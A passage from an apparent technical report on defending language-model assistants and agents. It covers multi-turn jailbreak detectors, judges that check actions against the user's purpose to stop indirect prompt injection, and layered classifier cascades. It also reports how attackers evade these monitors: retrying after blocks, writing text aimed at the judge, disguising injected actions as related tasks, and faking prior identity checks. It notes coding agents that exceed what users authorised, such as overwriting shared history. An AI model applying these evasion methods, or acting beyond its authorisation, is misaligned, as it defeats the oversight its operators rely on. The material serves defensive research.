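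TurnGate checks the answer before delivery because the danger depends on how much detail the answer gives. If the answer supplies the last missing detail, this check is the final chance to stop it. A detector that reads only the questions has to predict how much detail the answer will give. However, TurnGate makes the user wait until the answer is complete and has been checked.

To build their training and test sets, Shen and colleagues started from 400 harmful and 400 harmless goals, split equally between chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated agent pursued each goal with GPT-5.2, changing its approach when an answer was unhelpful. Twenty conversations per goal gave 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations. One model marked the closure turn, and another checked that the conversation contained enough information to achieve the goal at that turn but not one turn earlier. No goal appeared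 in both sets.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to pass or block each turn. A second stage used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its decisions. TurnGate earned rewards for passing turns before closure and blocking at closure. It lost points for missing the closure turn, blocking a harmless conversation or blocking too early, with larger penalties for earlier blocks.

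**Results.** The table compares TurnGate with some of the other detectors on the test set.

| Detector | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks blocked at closure | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2, questions and answers | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, questions only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
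| Qwen3-4B, whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of attacks in time, far more than any other detector with a similar rate of false alarms. Its timing is less impressive. Reinforcement learning cut missed attacks by 20.2 percentage points, but early blocks rose by 13.1 points and blocks at the right turn by only 7.1.

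On the project's web page, *TurnGate*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain their main score with a conversation whose closure turn is 4. A block at turn 4 scores 1, a block at turn 2 scores 0.5, and a block after turn 4 scores 0. TurnGate's overall score implies that its early blocks came, on average, less than halfway to closure. Blocking a real attacker early does no harm in itself, but it suggests that TurnGate often reacts to something other than the dangerous answer.

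The defence blocked 16.6% of harmless conversations, which is a more direct measure of its effect on honest users. That is about one conversation in six, although Shen and colleagues call over-refusal low. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless conversations were designed to share technical vocabulary with the attacks.

The table doesn't show how much TurnGate gains from reading the answers, because it includes no version of TurnGate trained on questions alone. GPT-5.2 missed fewer attacks when it read only the questions, but it also blocked twice as many harmless conversations. This may be because its instructions also changed. When it read only the questions, it was told to look for malicious intent across them, and when it also read the answers, it was told to look for harmful content in the latest one.

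A persistent attacker can still get past TurnGate. In a live test, an automated attacker could back up after a block and try another route. It succeeded 26% of the time with five attempts and almost 68% of the time with 25. Against the nearest competing defence, it succeeded about 77% of the time with 25 attempts.

TurnGate also does much worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When tested on chemistry, the cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of attacks and blocked 26.1% of harmless conversations, compared with 11.8% and 2.6% for the chemistry version.

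The closure turn is an estimate, because an attacker who already knows half of what they need reaches closure sooner than a beginner, and a detector can't reliably tell the two apart.

### Conf-Guard

TurnGate has no guarantee on how many attacks it will stop. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) provides one for any detector that scores a conversation as it develops. It uses conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold from labelled examples without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

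Conf-Guard withholds the answer and ends the conversation when the conversation's score falls to a threshold. A low score means that the conversation looks dangerous, so raising the threshold stops conversations earlier. To set the threshold, the developer collects $n$ malicious conversations and, in each one, labels the last turn before an unsafe answer. The developer then picks the lowest threshold that stops at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of these conversations in time, where $\gamma$ is the share of attacks the developer wants to stop.

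With 99 conversations and a target of 90%, for example, the threshold has to stop at least 90 of them. A target of 95% requires at least 19 conversations, and with fewer, Conf-Guard would withhold even the first answer of every conversation.

The guarantee is

$$P(\tau \le \tau^*) \ge \gamma$$

where $\tau$ is the last turn whose answer the user receives, and $\tau^*$ is the last turn before the first unsafe answer. In words, a new malicious conversation has at least a probability $\gamma$ of ending before the user sees anything unsafe.

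This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new attacks. An unlucky set can therefore produce a threshold that stops fewer attacks than guaranteed, and some kinds of attack may get through more often than others. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that blocked everybody would satisfy it. E-valuator's threshold limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed attacks.

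Conf-Guard's guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration conversations and the new one would be equally probable in any order. This holds if the conversations are independent and their attackers come from one fixed population. Attackers can change tactics within a conversation, as long as those in the calibration set did so in the same way.

The assumption fails if the population changes, for instance when a new technique spreads or attackers learn what the defence blocks and avoid it. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, so an attacker who starts again after every block has a better chance than $1-\gamma$ of eventually succeeding.

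Zhang and colleagues tested a change of this kind by calibrating on ten attack strategies and testing on three others. The guarantee usually held but sometimes failed, for example with Prompt Guard 2 as the detector. They found no violations in 78 combinations of dataset, detector and setting when the calibration and test attacks came from the same source.

The share of harmless conversations a defence must block to catch most attacks varies widely with the type of attack. Zhang and colleagues combined existing detectors with a second score that measures how far a turn is from known harmless ones. With thresholds that blocked 5% of harmless conversations, the best combination let through 3.4% of attacks generated by GPT-4.1, 12.5% of those generated by Gemini, and 47.2% of human-written attacks from the MHJ collection. In all three tests, the researchers had instructed the protected model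 to comply easily. At those thresholds, the guarantee for the human-written attacks covered only 44.5% of them. To guarantee 90%, an operator would have to block many more honest users.

In these experiments, judging answers instead of questions let fewer attacks through on all six datasets when Qwen3Guard was the underlying detector and 5% of harmless conversations were blocked. With WildGuard, judging answers helped on the two datasets of human-written attacks but made the results worse on the four generated ones, so developers should probably test both approaches.

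### What to do after an alarm

TurnGate can only pass or block an answer, but Shen and colleagues suggest adding milder responses, such as removing the dangerous part, offering a safe alternative or asking a clarifying question. Schirmer and colleagues also mention sending the case to a stronger detector or a human reviewer.

| Response | Effect on an attack | Cost to an honest user | At the bank |
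|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Stops the answer, but reveals that something triggered the defence | The task fails | The assistant withholds the account details |
| Answer less fully | Withholds the dangerous part | Some useful detail is missing | The assistant explains the procedure but gives no account details |
| Ask for clarification | Stops the attack if someone can verify the reply | A short delay | The assistant asks for the reference number of the identity check |
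| Hand over to a person | Stops the attack if that person has better evidence | A longer delay and less privacy | A supervisor calls the colleague |
| Flag silently | Stops nothing immediately, but gives the attacker no feedback | Less privacy | The security team later compares the conversation with the call records |

Each response needs its own threshold. Suppose that releasing details to an impostor costs the bank $5,000, refusing an honest clerk costs $50, and asking for a reference number costs $1. If both responses would prevent the release, refusing is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about 1%, and asking is worthwhile above about 0.02%. A defence can therefore justify asking on a weak suspicion, well before it has enough evidence to refuse.

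At the clerk's first message, the assistant should explain which checks a caller must pass, since knowing them doesn't expose anybody's account. When the clerk claims that a colleague has done the checks, the assistant can ask for the reference number. Asking "Are you sure?" would be pointless, since a dishonest clerk would say yes.

When the clerk asks for the account details, the assistant should withhold them until it finds the record of the check. If the record is missing, a supervisor can call the colleague, who may have done the check and forgotten to record it. If nobody can confirm the check, the assistant should refuse and tell the clerk to verify the caller again. This delays an honest clerk by a few minutes but keeps the customer's details private.

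An alarm that detects an approaching release of information wouldn't be enough here. Raghav's probe also flagged disclosures the operator had permitted, and a second check of the text didn't fix the false alarms. The bank's assistant legitimately releases account details all day, so a similar probe would probably flag much of its normal work. Looking up the record takes little enough work to do before every release, whether or not a detector has raised an alarm.

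## How can a second model judge whether a system is doing its intended job?

The bank can look up identity checks in its account system, but much of an assistant's work leaves no such record. If a clerk asks for a summary of a customer's letter and the assistant starts writing an email, no database entry shows whether the email is part of the job. A judge model can compare the email with the clerk's request.

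The judge receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, or both, along with some of the history and the answer or action that the protected model proposes. It decides whether the proposal serves the instructions or request it was given. Designers disagree mostly about how much history to include, because the history contains both evidence the judge needs and text an attacker can use to mislead it.

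### Purpose and harm

A harmful action can be within a system's purpose, and a harmless one can be outside it. At the bank, the four combinations could look like this:

| | Within purpose | Outside purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | The assistant tells a clerk which checks a caller must pass | A line in a customer's letter gets the assistant to book a branch appointment that nobody asked for |
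| **Harmful** | The assistant releases account details after a proper check, but the caller is an impostor with stolen documents | The assistant releases account details with no check on record |

A harm classifier tries to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, while a purpose judge tries to determine whether the assistant is doing its intended job. A purpose judge should let the impostor's request through, because the assistant is doing what the bank told it to do.

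Indirect prompt injection often produces actions that look harmless but nobody requested. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks how to prepare one dish on a menu. A line in the menu's footer tells the assistant to add instructions and costs for all the other dishes. A harm classifier would probably allow these additions, but the user didn't ask for them and has to pay for the extra text.

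Attackers can also make a dangerous action look like routine work. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested attacks that hide instructions in a software tool's description and present the dangerous step as necessary for the tool to run. Filters based on Llama Guard lowered the success of these attacks by only 15.3% on GPT-4o, and the success rate rose on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A purpose judge has an advantage against planted instructions because the attacker doesn't write the user's request. The attacker can reword the instruction many times, but the resulting action still has to do something the user didn't ask for.

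This advantage disappears when the user is the suspect. Jia and colleagues' system checks actions only against the user's goals, so it would approve giving the clerk the account details, since the clerk asked for them. To catch the clerk, a judge also needs the bank's rule about identity checks.

### Reading the whole run: AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, a free security toolkit Meta released in April 2025 that also includes Prompt Guard 2. AlignmentCheck's judge is a general language model prompted with a few worked examples. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of Meta's research, identifies the model as Llama 4 Maverick.

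Meta's *AlignmentCheck* uses a judge that reads everything the agent has done, including its written reasoning, and compares it with the user's stated objective. If the agent departs from that objective, LlamaFirewall stops it. The reasoning can reveal a change of goal before the agent acts on it, for instance if the bank's assistant writes that it should first do what the customer's letter says.

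On Meta's private test, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) call AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta already uses the LlamaFirewall toolkit in its own products.

### Checking each instruction: Task Shield

Task Shield breaks the conversation into separate instructions. A language model first extracts the user's goals from the user's messages and adds them to a list. It then extracts every instruction from the agent's messages and from the results that tools return, including instructions that are only implied. For each instruction $e$ and each user goal $t_j$, the model gives a score $c$ between 0 and 1 for how much the instruction helps to achieve the goal. The total is

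$$C(e) = \sum_j c(e, t_j)$$

Task Shield flags an instruction if its scores for the user's tasks total 0. Suppose the clerk has asked for a summary of a customer's letter and a draft reply. The letter contains a request to enclose a form and a hidden instruction to email the account history to an outside address. Enclosing the form might score 0 for the summary and 0.6 for the reply, so it passes. Sending the email scores 0 for both, so Task Shield flags it.

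The scores are on a scale because useful steps are often indirect. For example, checking which meeting rooms are free doesn't book one, but it helps. But the cutoff at zero is lenient, so an injected action that seems even slightly useful can pass.

When Task Shield flags a tool call, it blocks the call and sends the agent a message identifying the problematic instruction and the user's goals. The agent can then try something else. If the flagged instruction is in a tool's result, the agent still receives the full result, with a warning.

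### Comparing short task labels: PromptSleuth

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the operator's instructions and the incoming text as tasks of two to five words each, such as "manage email" or "send API token" (an API token works like a password for software). The model then marks each incoming task as related or unrelated to the operator's tasks. PromptSleuth flags the whole input if any incoming task is unrelated.

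The labels remove most of the wording that an attacker controls, so a paraphrased attack should get the same label as the original. But they also remove details. Wang and colleagues report that PromptSleuth has trouble when the user wants the cheapest hotel and an injection asks for the most expensive one, because both tasks involve booking a hotel. At the bank, the label "release account details" is related to the assistant's job whether or not anyone has checked the caller's identity.

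### Reading only the actions: Chrome and Claude Code

Google takes the opposite approach to AlignmentCheck in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an agent that carries out tasks on websites. One model, the planner, reads the pages and plans each action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, such as its type, and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner gets feedback and can try again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

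Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a similar check in its auto mode. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier (a judge model in this report's terms) decides instead. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described it. Reading files and editing files within the project don't need its approval, but most other actions do.

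The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's text, because the agent could use it to argue that a dangerous action is safe or that the user has already approved it. It also removes tool results, which could contain injected instructions. If the agent follows an instruction in a file and tries to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't see the file, but it can still tell that the user didn't ask for this.

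Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier received the agent's text and the tool results as well, it did worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged, and can still allow them. The second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% in a collection of real cases where the agent had gone too far.

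### Attack reduction, false blocks and cost

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AlignmentCheck and Task Shield under the same conditions, using GPT-4o as the agent and three collections of indirect prompt injections, including AgentDojo. The other figures in the table come from each system's developers.

| Judge | Attacks | False blocks | Cost |
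|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | Success fell from 23.7% to 9.1% | 0% to 15% of harmless tasks, depending on the setting | Twice the tokens and 2.8 times the running time |
| Task Shield | Success fell from 23.7% to 0.4% | Flagged something in 12.5% to 75% of harmless tasks | About 62 times the tokens and 3.5 times the running time |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5 mini | Missed 3.4% of injections in AgentDojo | 2.4% | 13.6 seconds per check |
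| User Alignment Critic | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Missed 17% of real excessive actions and 5.7% of synthetic data thefts | 0.4% of ordinary actions | A few extra tokens per action |

Task Shield stopped far more attacks than AlignmentCheck, but it used an average of 501,000 tokens per task, compared with 8,000 for the unprotected agent. It calls a language model for every tool call and every result, which is probably too expensive for most services. The AgentDojo results may not be independent of Jia and colleagues' results, because Ji and colleagues' figures match them to the second decimal for the three attacks that both papers cover. The results on the other two collections are new.

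AlignmentCheck's average combines results that vary widely between collections. Attack success fell from 15.6% to 1.7% on AgentDojo, but only from 31.0% to 13.8% on Agent Security Bench, where the attacker's tools resemble the ones the user needs.

PromptSleuth takes only 1.8 seconds with the faster GPT-4.1 mini, but with that model it missed 5.3% of AgentDojo's injections. On Wang and colleagues' own test, it wrongly flagged 14.5% of harmless inputs with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.08% with GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 mini, the weaker model, often misclassified ordinary data as a task.

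The 17% for auto mode comes from just 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a later, larger experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, they weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

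An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 indirect injections ten times each on several agents. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the judge works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against those models without it. The results for OpenAI's agent, Codex, are more informative. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex has a separate reviewer for actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer, although the sandbox, rather than the reviewer, may have stopped some of them. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer after the test.

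### Vague and changing purposes

A second model can only judge an action against a purpose that somebody has stated. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, auto mode's classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

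A clearer statement of what the user has authorised helps much more. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the permission checkers of three coding agents twice on the same recorded actions, once with the original request and once with a statement of the authorised scope added.

| Product | Unauthorised actions missed | Missed with a scope statement | Authorised actions blocked | Blocked with a scope statement |
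|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The test had only 24 unauthorised actions for Claude Code, 84 for Codex and 35 for Qwen Code. Its authorised actions were probably also harder to judge than everyday ones, which would explain why Claude Code blocked 42% of them but only 0.4% of the actions in Anthropic's own traffic. Still, both kinds of error fell for all three products, whereas moving a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other.

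Codex's high miss rate also shows why an approval rate is weak evidence of good judgement. OpenAI reports that, in a sample of internal traffic, its reviewer approved 99.1% of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox, but a reviewer that approved every request would score 100%.

Someone has to write the scope statement, but most users won't list everything an agent may do. By default, auto mode therefore treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation because the job could belong to someone else.

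Purposes can also change during a session. Task Shield's published procedure adds new goals to the list but never removes old ones. If the clerk asks for an address change and then cancels the request, the address change still counts as a goal. AlignmentCheck, as *Cybersecurity for Agents* describes it, uses the objective in the user's first message, so it could flag an agent for following a later request. A judge that receives all the user's messages in order can at least detect that the user has changed their mind.

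When an agent delegates work, the helper agent gets its instructions from the main agent instead of the user. If the judge reads only the helper's conversation, every task looks like a request from the user. Auto mode therefore also checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the judge can still compare it with the user's own words.

### Legitimate side tasks

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions that it finds elsewhere. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list. The list includes paying an electricity bill and buying groceries, and both become part of the job even though the user never mentioned them. If an attacker can add a line to the list, the judge has no easy way to tell that line from the others.

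Even without an attack, a judge can wrongly flag useful steps as distractions. Task Shield flagged something in 75% of AgentDojo's harmless office tasks and 45% of its travel tasks. The agent still completed 83.5% of all harmless tasks, slightly more than the 80.4% it completed without Task Shield. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, which lets the agent correct or justify its course instead of ending the task.

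Auto mode also returns a reason when it blocks an action, and the agent usually finds another way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user takes over the approvals. If a single block ended the run instead, a false-block rate of 0.4% would stop about a third of runs with 100 checked actions, assuming the errors were independent.

The limit on blocked actions also leaves an attacker fewer retries and catches an honest agent that keeps trying to get around a restriction.

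### Misleading the judge

An attacker who can write text that the judge reads can try to influence the verdict directly. Ji and colleagues tested injections with one part for the judge and another for the agent. They adapted the text to Task Shield's instructions, and attack success against Task Shield rose from 2.07% to 5.37%. They didn't optimise the text, so a more determined attacker would probably do better.

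A judge's own reasoning can also lead it to a wrong verdict. In one of Ji and colleagues' cases, a user asked an agent to compare the past performance of investment portfolios, and an injection made the agent try to create an account. AlignmentCheck approved the action, reasoning that although it didn't directly match the task, the agent might need the account to get the data. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake, because the judge produced the justification itself.

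Showing the judge only the user's request and the proposed actions removes the attacker's most direct way to influence the judge. But the judge then can't check where the details of an action came from. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, and the assistant proposes a payment to an account number that appears in the file but not in the clerk's request. Without the file, the judge can't tell whether the number belongs to the real supplier or to an attacker who altered the bill. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and accepts it in order to protect the classifier from prompt injections.

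Ji and colleagues found a related weakness when they rewrote injections to use the same tools as the user's task, or similar ones. For example, if the user was working with shared files, an instruction to email private messages was changed to copy them into a shared document. The attack success rate against AlignmentCheck rose from 0.84% to 3.37%. These numbers are approximate because the attacker had to guess the user's request and a language model judged whether each attack had worked.

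A judge can recover some of this context from sources that an attacker doesn't control. After the safety organisation Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. However, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* found that adding tool results and facts about an action's target barely changed the average miss rate, from 58% to 59%, but reduced false blocks from 25% to 16%. The miss rate fell from 80% to 56% with Claude Sonnet 5 but rose from 36% to 53% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

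Another option is to keep the conversation but label it. *Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes a judge that the company Parloa built for telephone agents that handle debts and payments. When Parloa tested an earlier version of its defences, callers got past them by claiming that a supervisor had already verified their identity.

Parloa's software now marks everything the caller said as untrusted and everything the system recorded as trusted. It also neutralises characters in the caller's words that could imitate these marks. Together, the marks and a change of text format improved detection by 11.6 percentage points for callers who faked a role.

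Two smaller changes also helped. Parloa first gave the judge the conversation as live chat messages, and the judge sometimes responded as the telephone agent instead of assessing it. Putting the whole transcript into one message solved this. Parloa also replaced raw tool results with short notes, such as "the agent called the verification tool", so that a caller has less to imitate. At the bank, the note would need to include the result, because the tool also runs when a caller fails the check.

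In Parloa's test of 1,803 conversations, the judge caught 91.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of legitimate callers, with a typical response time of 284 milliseconds. It was weakest on faked roles, catching 88.8%. In most of those misses, the caller claimed in ordinary language that something had already happened, as the clerk did in the remark about the colleague.

### How independent is the judge?

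An attack has to mislead the agent and also get past the judge, so its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{agent misled}) \times P(\text{judge misses} \mid \text{agent misled})$$

Suppose 20% of injections mislead the agent and the judge misses 10% of all injections. If their errors are independent, 2% of injections succeed. But if the judge misses only injections that also mislead the agent, 10% succeed, and the judge is much less useful than its recall suggests.

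Judges and agents may share errors because they often come from the same developer. Google built both Chrome's planner and its critic with Gemini, and Claude Code's classifier is another Claude model. Jia and colleagues used the same model as both judge and agent.

Even so, the judge worked well in their tests. Task Shield lowered the strongest attack's success rate from 47.69% to 2.07% with GPT-4o in both roles, and from 27.19% to 2.23% with GPT-4o mini in both. Apparently, a model that follows an injected instruction while doing a task can still recognise it when asked whether the instruction serves the user. Jia and colleagues didn't test a judge from another developer, so their results don't show whether one would have worked better.

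Using a stronger model from the same developer doesn't reliably help. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested this with all three products, and misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but this was because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests in the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In one set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

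There is more evidence for giving the judge different input from the agent's than for using a different model. A judge from another developer can still be misled by a planted message if it reads the same text as the agent. Withholding the message from the judge prevents this. Even with separate input, both models can make the same mistake without an attacker, such as interpreting "clean up" to include deleting shared files.

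Operators can measure how much the judge's errors overlap with the agent's by collecting attacks that already succeed against the agent and counting how many the judge misses. Ji and colleagues' averages imply that about 39% of the attacks that would have succeeded without AlignmentCheck still succeeded with it, whereas it missed only 17% in Meta's own test. The two tests used different attacks, so shared errors may explain only part of the gap.

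## How are the layers combined, and what does each add?

Overlapping errors are a problem for any two checks, including an agent and its judge. How much they matter depends on how the system combines the checks' verdicts into one decision. Acting only when every check flags a conversation reduces false alarms, while acting when any one check does reduces misses.

### Both must flag, or either may

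Suppose check A has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and check B has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent and both must flag, the rates multiply. The combined recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%.

If either check can flag a conversation, an attack gets through only when both miss it. Recall is then 1 − 0.05 × 0.10, or 99.5%. A harmless conversation has to pass both checks, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95%. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, 10 of them harmful.

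| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations caught, on average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 5,000 |
| B alone | 90% | 1% | 9.0 | 1,000 |
| Both must flag | 85.5% | 0.05% | 8.6 | 50 |
| Either may flag | 99.5% | 5.95% | 10.0 | 5,950 |

Requiring both checks misses about one more harmful conversation than using A alone, but removes 99% of A's false alarms. That is usually a good trade if an alarm leads to a refusal. If it leads only to a request for a reference number, the operator might prefer to act when either check raises an alarm.

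### When checks make the same mistakes

Independence is the optimistic assumption. If A and B miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

With no correlation, 0.5% of attacks get past both checks. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% do, or five times as many. The same formula applies to false alarms. If both checks must flag a conversation, a correlation of 0.3 raises the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.7%, which means 700 false alarms in the example instead of 50. In the worst case, requiring both checks to flag is no better than using B alone, and acting when either flags is no better than using A alone.

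Checks that read the same text often fail together, for example on harmless lessons about computer security.

Average recall can also hide a kind of attack that one check never catches. At the bank, the context-free classifier passes every message the clerk writes. If the bank acts only when both the classifier and the detector raise a flag, the clerk succeeds even when the detector flags the clerk with high confidence. Either check works better combined with the account-system lookup, because the clerk's wording doesn't affect the lookup.

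### Microsoft's two extra layers

The April 2024 Microsoft blog post *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* describes an early layered defense against attacks that escalate gradually. Microsoft's researchers had found that these attacks usually needed fewer than ten turns. The company already filtered individual prompts and instructed the model on how to behave, but its filters couldn't detect gradual escalation.

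Microsoft first gave its existing filters the earlier conversation as well as the latest prompt. This significantly reduced the attack's success, even though the filters themselves had not improved. Similarly, Qiu and Li later found that a detector did better with the conversation history than without it.

The second addition was AI Watchdog, a separate detection system trained on examples of attacks. Microsoft argues that this separation keeps malicious instructions from influencing the detector. That claim seems too strong, since Ji and colleagues later got past a separate judge by writing text aimed at it. Microsoft published no success rates for either layer, so we can't tell how much each one added.

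### Constitutional Classifiers++: from two checks to one

Anthropic has published much more detail about its own layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four successive systems for stopping Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic uses these rules to generate training examples for the classifiers.

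The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%. Because it judged inputs and outputs separately, an attacker could split the harmful meaning between them so that neither looked dangerous alone.

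The second system replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the input that produced it. It checks the prompt first, then rechecks the exchange after each batch of tokens Claude writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. The input includes the earlier turns, so the classifier can also use the conversation history.

Cunningham and colleagues had their existing input classifier read the answer as well as the input, which required no new training method. It replaced a smaller output classifier, and having the larger model read every answer raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

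### The cascade and its cost

To reduce this overhead, the third system used a cascade. A first classifier that uses little compute reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first can raise many false alarms without bothering users, because its alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the first stage's share of the total is

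$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.10 \times 1} \approx 0.77$$

This matches the 77% that the paper reports. Most of the money therefore went on screening ordinary conversations.

The third system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier gave a threefold reduction by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade. The arithmetic above predicts a factor of 2.3 from the cascade alone, so the rounded figures don't quite agree.

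A cascade misses any attack that its first stage fails to escalate, so its recall can't exceed that of the first stage. If the first stage is a context-free classifier, the case of the bank's clerk would never reach the better detector.

### The probe and its training

The first stage of the fourth system is a probe, a small classifier that reads Claude's activations, which reflect the whole conversation so far. The probe takes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

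Training the probe was harder because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to score it at about 50%.

The researchers made two changes. They first averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't cause an alarm. They then gave most of the weight in training to the places where the averaged score, $\bar z_t$, was highest:

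$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token $t$, and the constant $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three points. The weights are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost no penalty. If the exchange were harmless, the same scores would put nearly all the weight on the mistaken 4, and the penalty would be large. This weighting suits live use, where a single alarm stops the rest of the answer.

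Both changes helped, and combining them worked best. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, which can be positive or negative:

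$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the scores is less rigid than requiring both checks to flag or acting when either one does. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would not have. If the probe gives only 0.5, the final score is −0.175 and the system answers.

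The probe and the classifier work well together because their errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers. Their scores on the recorded attacks were less correlated, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers did. The measured gain is probably slightly too high, since the researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to measure it.

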